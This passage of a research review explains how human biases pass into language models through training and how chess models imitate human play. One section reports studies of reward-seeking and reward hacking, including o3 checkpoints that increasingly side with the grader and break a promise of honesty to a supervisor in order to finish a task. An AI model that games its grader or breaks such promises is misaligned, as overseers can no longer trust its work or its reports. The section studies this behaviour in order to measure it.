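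The proposed remedy requires no further training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. A model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical one, but its most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set. In creative writing, this prompt increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when the options should have been equally likely, the models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the right distribution.

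However, asking for probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that it worked about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

Typicality bias in raters cannot account for all the lost variety. In one model family that Zhang and colleagues tested, the diversity of poems fell from 45.4% to 20.8% during supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% during preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reports that the stage with the largest loss varies between model families. Sometimes the source is a specific set of training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern, with a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in one model's post-training data.

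### When the starting model outweighs the raters

Even a reward model that represents the raters perfectly can produce a language model that ignores many of them. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of raters split 51 to 49 between two answers. If training maximises the reward with no penalty, the language model always gives the majority's answer. They call it preference collapse when training virtually disregards minority preferences.

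The usual KL penalty prevents this outcome but causes another distortion, because it pulls the policy towards a starting model whose outputs may not match the raters' preferences. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion. The starting model suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10% of the time, while 60% of raters prefer tea. At β = 1, the trained model's odds of suggesting coffee are 9 × (40/60), or 6, so it still suggests coffee 86% of the time. If the starting model almost never suggested tea, the trained model would almost never suggest it either.

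Xiao and colleagues show that standard RLHF matches the raters in general only if β is 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does. Replacing the KL divergence with another standard measure of distance doesn't solve the problem, because the starting model still influences the result.

They looked for such imbalances by drawing pairs of answers from two small language models. The starting models often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward models' preferences were more even. Answer length may explain much of this. A model multiplies the probabilities of successive word fragments, so a longer answer usually has a far lower probability. The imbalance is also between exact wordings, and a model may express the same opinion in thousands of ways, so a low probability for one wording does not mean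 the model rarely expresses that opinion.

To fix this, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(y|x). The optimal probability of each answer is then proportional to e^r, so the odds between any two answers equal the raters' odds. A direct version worked badly because almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and nothing kept the policy close to normal language. One model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely word fragments it chooses between at each step, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF.

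The researchers therefore gave the variety bonus only to answers that were reasonably probable under the starting model and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The measure compares the trained model with the reward model, so it would not detect errors in the reward model itself.

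Matching the raters makes sense for drink suggestions but not for facts. In the running example, a model that matched the raters perfectly would still endorse the user's false belief 60% of the time.

### When raters want different things

A 60 to 40 vote can mean that each rater is undecided or that two groups want opposite things. An ordinary reward model cannot tell these cases apart because its training data does not identify the raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes each answer wins against the alternatives.

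The Borda count does not measure how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users vote on whether they want information about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to each of the 80% of users who have high incomes and find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to each of the others. Including it benefits users by 1.2 on average, but 80% vote against it. If the chatbot included it half the time before RLHF, it would include it 20% of the time afterward at β = 1 and only 0.1% at β = 5.

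The ranking can also depend on which other answers the raters see. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival with 60% of the votes. But B gets 40% of the votes against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B highest. Without C, it would score A highest. Raters may therefore have a reason to vote dishonestly. A rater who likes A best could help it by voting for C over B.

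Pooling raters' votes does less harm when the differences between raters are random. If each answer's value varies across raters in the same way around its average, independently of the other answers, the reward model still ranks answers by average value under mild conditions. But in general, no method can recover that ranking from pairwise votes alone, even with unlimited data, because the votes don't measure how much each person gains or loses.

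Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a collection of comparisons, some about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that used the low end of each answer's range did so 13% of the time, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A wide range can be a sign that raters disagree, but developers still have to decide whose preferences should count.

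### Separating goals from mistakes

Preference data also doesn't show when a rater is mistaken. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may choose an answer that agrees with the user because it feels supportive or because the rater shares the user's misconception. Both choices look the same in the data, although the first reflects what the rater wants and the second may be a mistake by a rater who wants the truth.

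Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planning algorithm, which turns those wants into actions and includes any systematic errors. Different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. For example, someone who chooses the agreeing answer 60% of the time may value agreement and usually choose what they value, or value correction and usually choose wrongly. Observing the person in more situations cannot show which explanation is right, because both can fit everything the person does.

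Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a reasonable preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, which scientists often use, is not enough to distinguish a person's true combination of goals and biases from others that would lead to very bad decisions. Given a complete description of a person's behaviour, it takes only a few more words to add that the person wants exactly this, or that the person wants the exact opposite and always fails. Both explanations are nearly as simple as the description itself, while a true account of the person's goals and biases may be longer.

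The theorem shows that inferring people's goals requires assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, not that the goals are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative.

The Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF assumes that people usually choose what they value more, with random errors. This may be good enough if errors affect all answers alike, as in the favourable case that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified. But if people's errors favour answers that agree with them over answers that correct them, the reward model learns to score agreement as if people valued it.

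Developers can instead assume that raters make a more specific error and correct for it. Zhang and colleagues model a liking for typical text as a bias separate from quality, so a developer could estimate the strength of that bias, α, and subtract its contribution from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that cancels any extra reward for agreeing with false beliefs. If the assumption is wrong, the correction could remove something people value, such as the clarity of familiar wording.

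Researchers could also learn what errors people make from cases where the goal is known. For example, they could pay people to pick the correct answers to questions with known solutions, model their mistakes, and use that model to interpret votes on other questions. This avoids guessing what form the errors take, but it assumes that people make similar errors in both settings, and someone who easily notices a wrong sum may still miss a false claim about history.

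Developers could also give raters more time or better evidence and treat the resulting votes as closer to what the raters want. If a rater switches to the correction after reading a reliable source, the original vote was probably a mistake. If the rater still chooses the agreeing answer, they may value reassurance more than accuracy, and the developer has to decide whether the chatbot should provide that reassurance.

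## Experiments that change the training data or the starting model

When researchers change one part of a model's training and keep the rest the same, any difference in behaviour probably comes from that part. Comparing finished models from different companies can't provide this evidence, because their training text, demonstrations, ratings and network designs all differ.

When models trained on different data behave differently, the main alternative explanation is chance. Training shuffles the examples and sets some weights at random, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. A number called the seed controls this randomness. Researchers can repeat a run with several seeds to check whether changing the data makes more difference than changing the seed. Because pre-training is expensive, these experiments usually start with existing base models and vary only the training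 that follows.

### Biases before and after instruction tuning

In an early study, *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave three classic psychology tests to base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had fine-tuned on instructions paired with answers.

One test measures the certainty effect. In the first version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the second, it chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The second version multiplies both chances by four, so under standard theories of rational choice, a rational person would choose the same prize in both. But many people choose the $4,000 gamble in the first version and the certain $3,000 in the second.

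Another test measures the decoy effect. People choosing between two phones become more likely to pick one of them if the list also includes a third phone that is clearly worse than that one but not clearly worse than the other. The last test measures belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, people may accept the argument that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent, although the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

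The bias score is the share of cases in which a model gives the answer the bias favours, minus the share in which it gives that answer to a neutral version of the question. A score of 0 means no bias, 1 means the largest possible bias in the human direction, and a negative score means bias in the opposite direction.

| Test | GPT-3 → text-davinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
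| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy favours the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Decoy favours the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |

Belief bias rose in every pair. The certainty effect rose too, although the change in T5 was not statistically significant. An intermediate OpenAI model with instruction tuning but no RLHF scored 0.24 on the certainty effect, between GPT-3's 0.00 and text-davinci-003's 0.67. Itzhak and colleagues take this as a sign that RLHF can add to the bias, but OpenAI has not published exactly how the models differ.

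The decoy results are less consistent, and some of the scores are hard to interpret. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make that choice more common. GPT-3, a base model, almost always picked the last option in the list, whatever the options were. Its low bias score therefore doesn't prove that it had learned nothing from people about such choices.

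A further test in the same study supports this point. The prompt included a few unrelated sample questions, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to show the model what kind of answer to give. The base version of Mistral then scored 0.31 on the certainty effect, up from 0.03 and about the same as its instruction-tuned version. For Mistral, tuning may therefore have revealed a bias that was already there. However, the other base models stayed close to their original scores. The three model families also had such different tuning data that the study could not show what in the tuning had raised the scores.

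### Swapping the instruction data

Three of the same researchers later designed an experiment to separate the base model's contribution from that of the instruction data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their instruction data. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own dataset and on the other model's, with three seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in the fine-tuned models.

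They chose these models because tuning had changed them in different ways. In T5, instruction tuning had raised all three scores they compared. In OLMo, it had raised belief bias on invalid arguments from 0.00 to 0.53, but lowered it on valid arguments from 0.04 to −0.32 and lowered the certainty effect from 0.00 to −0.13. So instruction tuning doesn't always produce the pattern from 2023, and can also push a model away from a human bias.

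On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most models kept the direction of their base model. If the instruction data caused these differences, the models should instead have taken on the pattern of the dataset they were trained on. The researchers also compared the models across all 32 biases, treating each model's scores as a point in space. Models with the same base model formed tighter groups than models with the same instruction data.

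The groups still overlapped a great deal. The silhouette score, a standard measure of how well groups separate, is near 0 when they overlap and 1 when they are fully distinct. It was 0.10 when the researchers grouped models by base model, 0.03 when they grouped them by instruction data and 0.01 for random groups. Models from different groups were about 12% further apart than models from the same group when grouped by base model, and about 4% further apart when grouped by instruction data. This is good evidence that the base model affected the biases more than the instruction data did, but not that it fully determined them.

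Chance also mattered, because a bias could be close to zero with some seeds and much larger with others. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the developers' own tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Some of the mismatch may come from shortcuts that Itzhak and colleagues took to save computing power. They trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and cut T5's instruction data from 15 million examples to 350,000.

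OLMo and T5 differ in size and network design as well as in their pre-training text, and any of these differences could affect how the models answer. The researchers reduced this problem with a second comparison, using versions of Llama-2 and Mistral with about seven billion parameters each that other people had fully fine-tuned on the same two instruction datasets. These models also grouped mainly by base model. Isolating the effect of the text would require pre-training one network design on different collections of writing and then tuning every copy in the same way, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

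The experiment also covers only supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. A dataset written to teach a particular bias might have a larger effect, and RLHF could still amplify a bias, whichever base model it came from.

### The same ratings on different base models

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so training on ratings adjusts weights that already reflect earlier training. Ratings therefore may not correct everything a base model inherited, even though developers collect them to find out what people want.

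Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten public reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. This gave them each model's full ranking, not just its scores for answers a chatbot happened to produce. They then used lists of words that psychologists had coded by hand to compare two kinds of values. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family".

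The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama models. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing instead of the greatest, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just how common a word is.

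These reward models came from several developers, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from a Llama model with three billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion, using the same preference data and training settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Llama's scores for words like "families" rose, as did Gemma's scores for words like "choice", but the gap never closed.

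In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, the gap shrank as the dataset grew, and the researchers estimate that it took roughly 100,000 or more comparisons to close most of it. This estimate does not carry over to other models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than Gemma, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may also preserve its leanings.

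The starting models in these experiments had already been through their companies' post-training, which could have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the models assigned to the same words and found the same split in the versions that had only had pre-training. They did not establish what caused the split. It could be the choice of text or something else about how each company trained its model. The tests mostly used one-word answers, and nobody has shown how strongly these leanings affect a chatbot's longer replies.

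Such a leaning can affect a chatbot twice, because RLHF combines the starting model's probabilities with the reward. Suppose raters are evenly split between two answers, but the starting model gives the first twice as often as the second. With an accurate reward model, the two answers get equal scores, so training leaves the odds at 2 to 1 and the chatbot gives the first answer 67% of the time. If the reward model has inherited the leaning and scores the first answer 0.2 higher, then at β = 5 training multiplies the odds by e¹, or about 2.7, and the chatbot gives the first answer 84% of the time. A researcher who looked only at the finished chatbot might wrongly conclude that the raters preferred the first answer.

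### Training a model on choices from psychology experiments

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a model they described in *Nature* in 2025, on data much closer to a record of human biases than the datasets in the experiments above, which were not designed for that purpose. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. Because Centaur started as Llama, comparing the two shows the effect of training on those choices.

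Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data more accurately than Llama did, and more accurately than existing models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure. One would expect imitation training to produce this result, and to pass on people's mistakes along with their good decisions.

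Researchers disagree about what such success shows. A model that predicts people's choices across many kinds of experiment may have learned something about how people decide, and psychologists could study the model to find out what. But it may instead have found patterns that predict choices without causing them. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that accurate prediction is evidence only that a model has captured patterns in what people choose. For example, someone who turns down a gamble may dislike losses, dislike risk, or have paid attention to only one of the outcomes. A model could predict the refusal equally well whichever of these is the reason.

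Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, accept that models trained on large collections of behaviour usually predict well but explain little. They therefore train a language model to reason in words about a risky choice before predicting what a person will choose, and reward it when the prediction is right. They report good explanations and strong predictions. Wang considers such reasoning better evidence than prediction alone, but points out that training can favour any text that leads to the right prediction, even if it describes nothing that happened in the person's mind.

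Predicting people's choices is enough to answer the narrower question of whether a human tendency passed into the model, as long as the situations resemble those in the data. The dispute matters more when they don't. If one model has learned that people dislike losses and another has learned that people avoid certain wordings, their predictions may match for every recorded choice but differ for a new gamble that describes a loss in unfamiliar words. Wang recommends tests that distinguish such explanations, for example by changing what counts as a gain or a loss and checking whether the model's predictions change as people's choices do.

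### Learning to please the grader

Training can also strengthen a tendency that no one demonstrated or rated highly. When a model is trained on checkable tasks, a program called a grader scores its answers. The model may learn to do what the developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two behaviors look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat-racing program that spun in circles to collect points. The program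 was reward hacking, but it could not have been reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

To change a model's beliefs, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy of the model read that graders reward one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. Another copy read the reverse. If R₁ is how often the first copy uses the grader's supposed style, and R₂ is how often the second copy uses that same style, the measure is

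gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users', and a negative gap means the reverse. The documents had to include both preferences because, in early trials with only one, models treated one party's preference as shared by the others. The documents never described AI models following the grader, because the model might then have copied that behaviour instead of showing its own tendency.

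The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

The researchers then tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents instead set users, leadership and an invented European law against each other, how much the model favored one over another changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to any preference it had read about.

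In another test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. Some copies were told that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others were told the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
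|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late model broke its promise before it read any of the documents. Reading that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore hardly changed its behaviour, whereas reading that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. The early model broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because all of the documents discussed honesty and so brought it to mind.

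The saved copies share a starting model and differ in how much training they had received, so the training probably caused the change. But the comparison follows one run of one model, and the size of the trend varied between sets of tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after training on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Such training evidently does not always make a model measurably seek reward.

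What the model learns during this stage also matters. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had been trained in reward hacking. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Human text may still have supplied the idea of reward-seeking, because pre-training data describes students who guess what an examiner wants and employees who work towards whatever their manager measures. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model which strategies from its pre-training data to use for which problems, and that this selection sometimes improves performance more than refining the strategies does. If reward-seeking spreads in the same way, the model first learned it from human text, and grading then made it common. The o3 experiment cannot test this,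 because every copy had the same pre-training.

### Why traits spread during training

A trait can become common even if the starting model rarely shows it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less frequent. Van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research checked it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

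A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model has a separate trick for each kind of task, and uses that trick 1,000 times as often as it reasons about the grader. Suppose also that both strategies earn the same reward, and that each round of training adds 0.01 to the log-weight of every strategy that works on that round's task. After 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, both strategies have gained 10, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 1,000 rounds are instead spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick works in only 10 rounds and gains 0.1, while reasoning about the grader works in every round and gains 10. On any given task, the odds that the model reasons about the grader rather than using the trick rise by a factor of e^9.9, or about 20,000, from 1:1,000 to 20:1. The model then reasons about the grader roughly 95% of the time.

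*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reached a similar hypothesis with its own toy model. In that model, reward-seeking took over even when its starting probability was very low, provided the training was diverse enough. This would make it hard to keep reward-seeking out by removing most examples of it from the pre-training text.

The calculation assumes that a lesson about the grader learned on one task carries over fully to all the others. If it carries over only weakly, training can still favour the local tricks, even though each gets fewer rounds. A reader of *Physics of RL* likewise commented that the outcome depends on how well reward-seeking transfers compared with how quickly the model learns local skills. Another comment noted that arithmetic also generalises well but doesn't involve seeking reward. Varied training should therefore strengthen useful general skills too, and a model that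 can solve each task directly may gain little from guessing what the grader wants.

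## Chess models trained on human games

Online chess provides an exact record of human behaviour that a model might learn, which studies of language models rarely have. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes its members' games with every move and the time left on each player's clock. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, chose chess partly because people play it at every level, from beginner to world champion, and partly because programs already beat all of them. Lack of skill therefore can't explain a program's failure to play like a strong human.

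Researchers can also measure skill and error. Each player has a rating, which rises after a win and falls after a loss. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected their data, the average rating on Lichess was 1525, and one player in ten was above 2000. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, scores the position before and after a move, and the drop in score measures how bad the move was. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

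### Predicting the next human move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg based their chess program, Maia, on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network that suggests promising moves with a search through the possible replies. Maia leaves out the search, and its network is trained to predict the next move in human games. Maia has nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games between players in its band.

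The researchers tested the copies on about 500,000 new positions from each band. They excluded opening moves, which people often play from memory, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock. For comparison, they also tested Stockfish and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that learned without human games.

| Program | Band it predicted best | Moves matched in that band |
|---|---|---|
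| Maia, trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 1900 | 41.1% |

Leela's 46% is a useful control because a program can match people on many moves without having learned anything from them. Some moves, such as taking back a piece, are so obviously good that any competent player finds them. Maia's training on human games accounts for the amount by which it exceeds Leela's match rate.

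Each Maia was most accurate at predicting the moves of players near its own rating band, and less accurate further away. These peaks are stronger evidence that each copy learned from its own players. Every version of Stockfish matched strong players better than weak ones, even when a shallow search made it play badly, so weakening a program evidently doesn't make it err as people do. Leela's accuracy hardly changed with the players' rating. Maia's peaks are usually a band or two above the players it was trained on, perhaps because stronger players make more good moves, which are easier to predict.

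Adding even a brief search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points, presumably because the search rejected tempting moves whose drawbacks people overlook. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Maia's developers Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time.

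### Later models

The nine original Maia networks, each trained on players of a different skill level, can differ by chance as well as by skill. In the same position, one network might predict the right move, the network for the next level up a serious mistake, and the one above that the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings as input. The probability it gave to the best move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of test positions, compared with about 1% for the original models. Its average accuracy in predicting human moves was 53.25%, compared with 51.39% for the best original network. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

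*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender et al., 2026) introduced Maia-3, which sees the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Earlier moves can reveal a person's plan, even though the current position is in principle nearly all a player needs. On one shared set of positions, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, GPT-3.5 (a general language model from OpenAI) 53.7%, Maia-2 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. History also seems to matter in *Otter* (2026), where a model given only the position matched 47.6% of moves and the full model, which also uses the game's history and the clock, matched 55.2%.

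All these models predict the typical moves of players at a given strength, but individuals differ. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapted Maia-2 to individual players and improved its predictions by about two percentage points, using only 20 games from each player. Outside chess, a network in the KataGo project predicts human moves in the board game Go based on the player's strength and era, according to *Matilda* (2026).

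No model could get close to 100% accuracy, because even the same person doesn't always choose the same move in the same position. Accuracy also can't show whether a model reproduces the players' variety, since it counts only the model's most probable move. Suppose 60% of players choose one move and 40% another. A model that gives these moves probabilities of 60% and 40% scores 60%, but so does a model that gives them 99% and 1%. Perplexity, measured here over moves instead of word fragments, would be 2.0 for the first model and 6.3 for the second, and lower is better. Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 reduced average perplexity to 4.07, from 4.67 for the best original Maia.

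### Matching how often people blunder

A more direct test is to sample moves from the model's probabilities and compare their quality with that of human moves. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) did this in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, using a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. They trained two nearly identical networks on Lichess games and gave only one of them the clock times and recent thinking times.

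People play much worse when short of time. Stockfish scored their average loss per move at 0.60 of a pawn when they had more than half their time left and 1.36 pawns when they had less than 5% left. The network that wasn't given the clock played worse than people with plenty of time and better than people who were running out, as expected if it had learned an average of the two.

| Positions where the player had under 5% of the time left | Blunders |
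|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Network with the clock | 11.4% |
| Same network, given the timing of a relaxed game | 9.0% |
| Network without the clock | 9.5% |

Every row used the same board positions, so harder positions can't explain the difference. The network reproduced the human blunder rate almost exactly when given the right information. But that rate is an average, so a model could match it while blundering in different positions from people. The blunder figures come from a single training run of each network.

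The original Maia models, Maia-2 and Maia-3 never learned from most such positions, because their developers removed moves made in severe time trouble. Dziwniel and Lu's two networks differed by only 0.73 points in overall accuracy, so a researcher could easily have missed how differently they blundered.

### A test for particular human biases

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) looked for specific habits in Maia. The "centaur" in the title is a team of a human and a chess program, not the Centaur model trained on psychology experiments. Maia stood in for the human, with Leela as its partner, and they wanted to check that Maia still played like a person in the unusual positions the team reached.

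Shoresh and Loewenstein took their list of biases from a book on good moves that people tend to overlook. According to the book, people prefer advancing to retreating and notice moves in the centre more readily than moves at the sides. They also follow rules taught in chess clubs, such as castling to protect the king, and favour forceful moves such as captures and checks. The researchers collected 10,000 pairs of moves from positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, and counted how often each program's move had these features.

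Most of the expected differences appeared. Maia chose more captures, checks and castling moves than Leela, moved knights, bishops and queens more often, and made fewer moves at the sides of the board. But it did not avoid backward moves any more than Leela did.

This is weak evidence about what Maia inherited. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared Maia with Leela rather than with people, so a difference could reflect an oddity of Leela's play. They included only positions where the programs disagreed, and only one Maia network, trained on games by players rated around 1900. They drew error bars but reported no significance tests. They also counted all captures together, without separating those that were mistakes or those that traded pieces to simplify the position.

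The result for backward moves is especially hard to interpret because Leela might also retreat rarely, in which case Maia could have the human aversion without differing from Leela. Also, the book claims that people miss good retreats, but the test counted retreats of any quality. A better test would pair positions where the best move is a retreat with equally difficult positions where it is an advance, and compare how often Maia and players of its level find each. Looking only at Maia's most probable move would not be enough, because always playing the most popular move can exaggerate a mild preference.

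### Playing better than every demonstrator

Always playing the most popular move can also make a model stronger than the people it copied. According to Anderson and colleagues, each Maia plays above the level of its training games because it acts like a committee of players whose mistakes tend to cancel out. The Maia trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 reached a rating of about 1500. This observation led to Zhang and colleagues' paper *Transcendence*, whose title is their term for a model outperforming every expert who supplied its data.

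They first proved that exact copying is not enough when k players contribute equally in every situation. If R is the average reward from a policy's moves, then

R(model) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(playerᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(playerᵢ)

A model that exactly copies a group of players who contribute equally to its training data earns their average reward, which can't exceed the best player's. If each player supplied more of the data in the situations they handled best, an exact copy might outperform all of them.

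Their second result is that a model can beat the best player at every sufficiently low sampling temperature if and only if it would beat that player by always choosing its most probable move.

For example, suppose two players each face ten possible moves in every position, only one of them good. One plays perfectly in the first half of the game and picks moves at random in the second, while the other does the reverse. Each player finds the good move 55% of the time. Averaging the two players' move probabilities in either half gives the good move 55% and each bad move 5%. A model that learns these averages and picks moves according to them also finds the good move 55% of the time, but if it always plays the most probable move, it finds the good move every time.

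To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks built like language models, with 50 million parameters each, on the written moves of Lichess games. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, with temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

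At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their players' maximum ratings only at low temperatures. The first network's gain of about 500 points is large. By Tang and colleagues' rule of thumb, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about 75% of games. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

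Zhang and colleagues also examined how temperature changed the moves of the network with a cap of 1000, using positions from 100 of its games against a weak version of Stockfish.

| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Move was Stockfish's first choice | Move was in Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

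The average gain of about two percentage points per move came largely from a few positions where the gain was much larger. This fits the idea that low temperature helps mainly by avoiding occasional blunders. The network made about 38 moves per game, so it had many chances to avoid a blunder.

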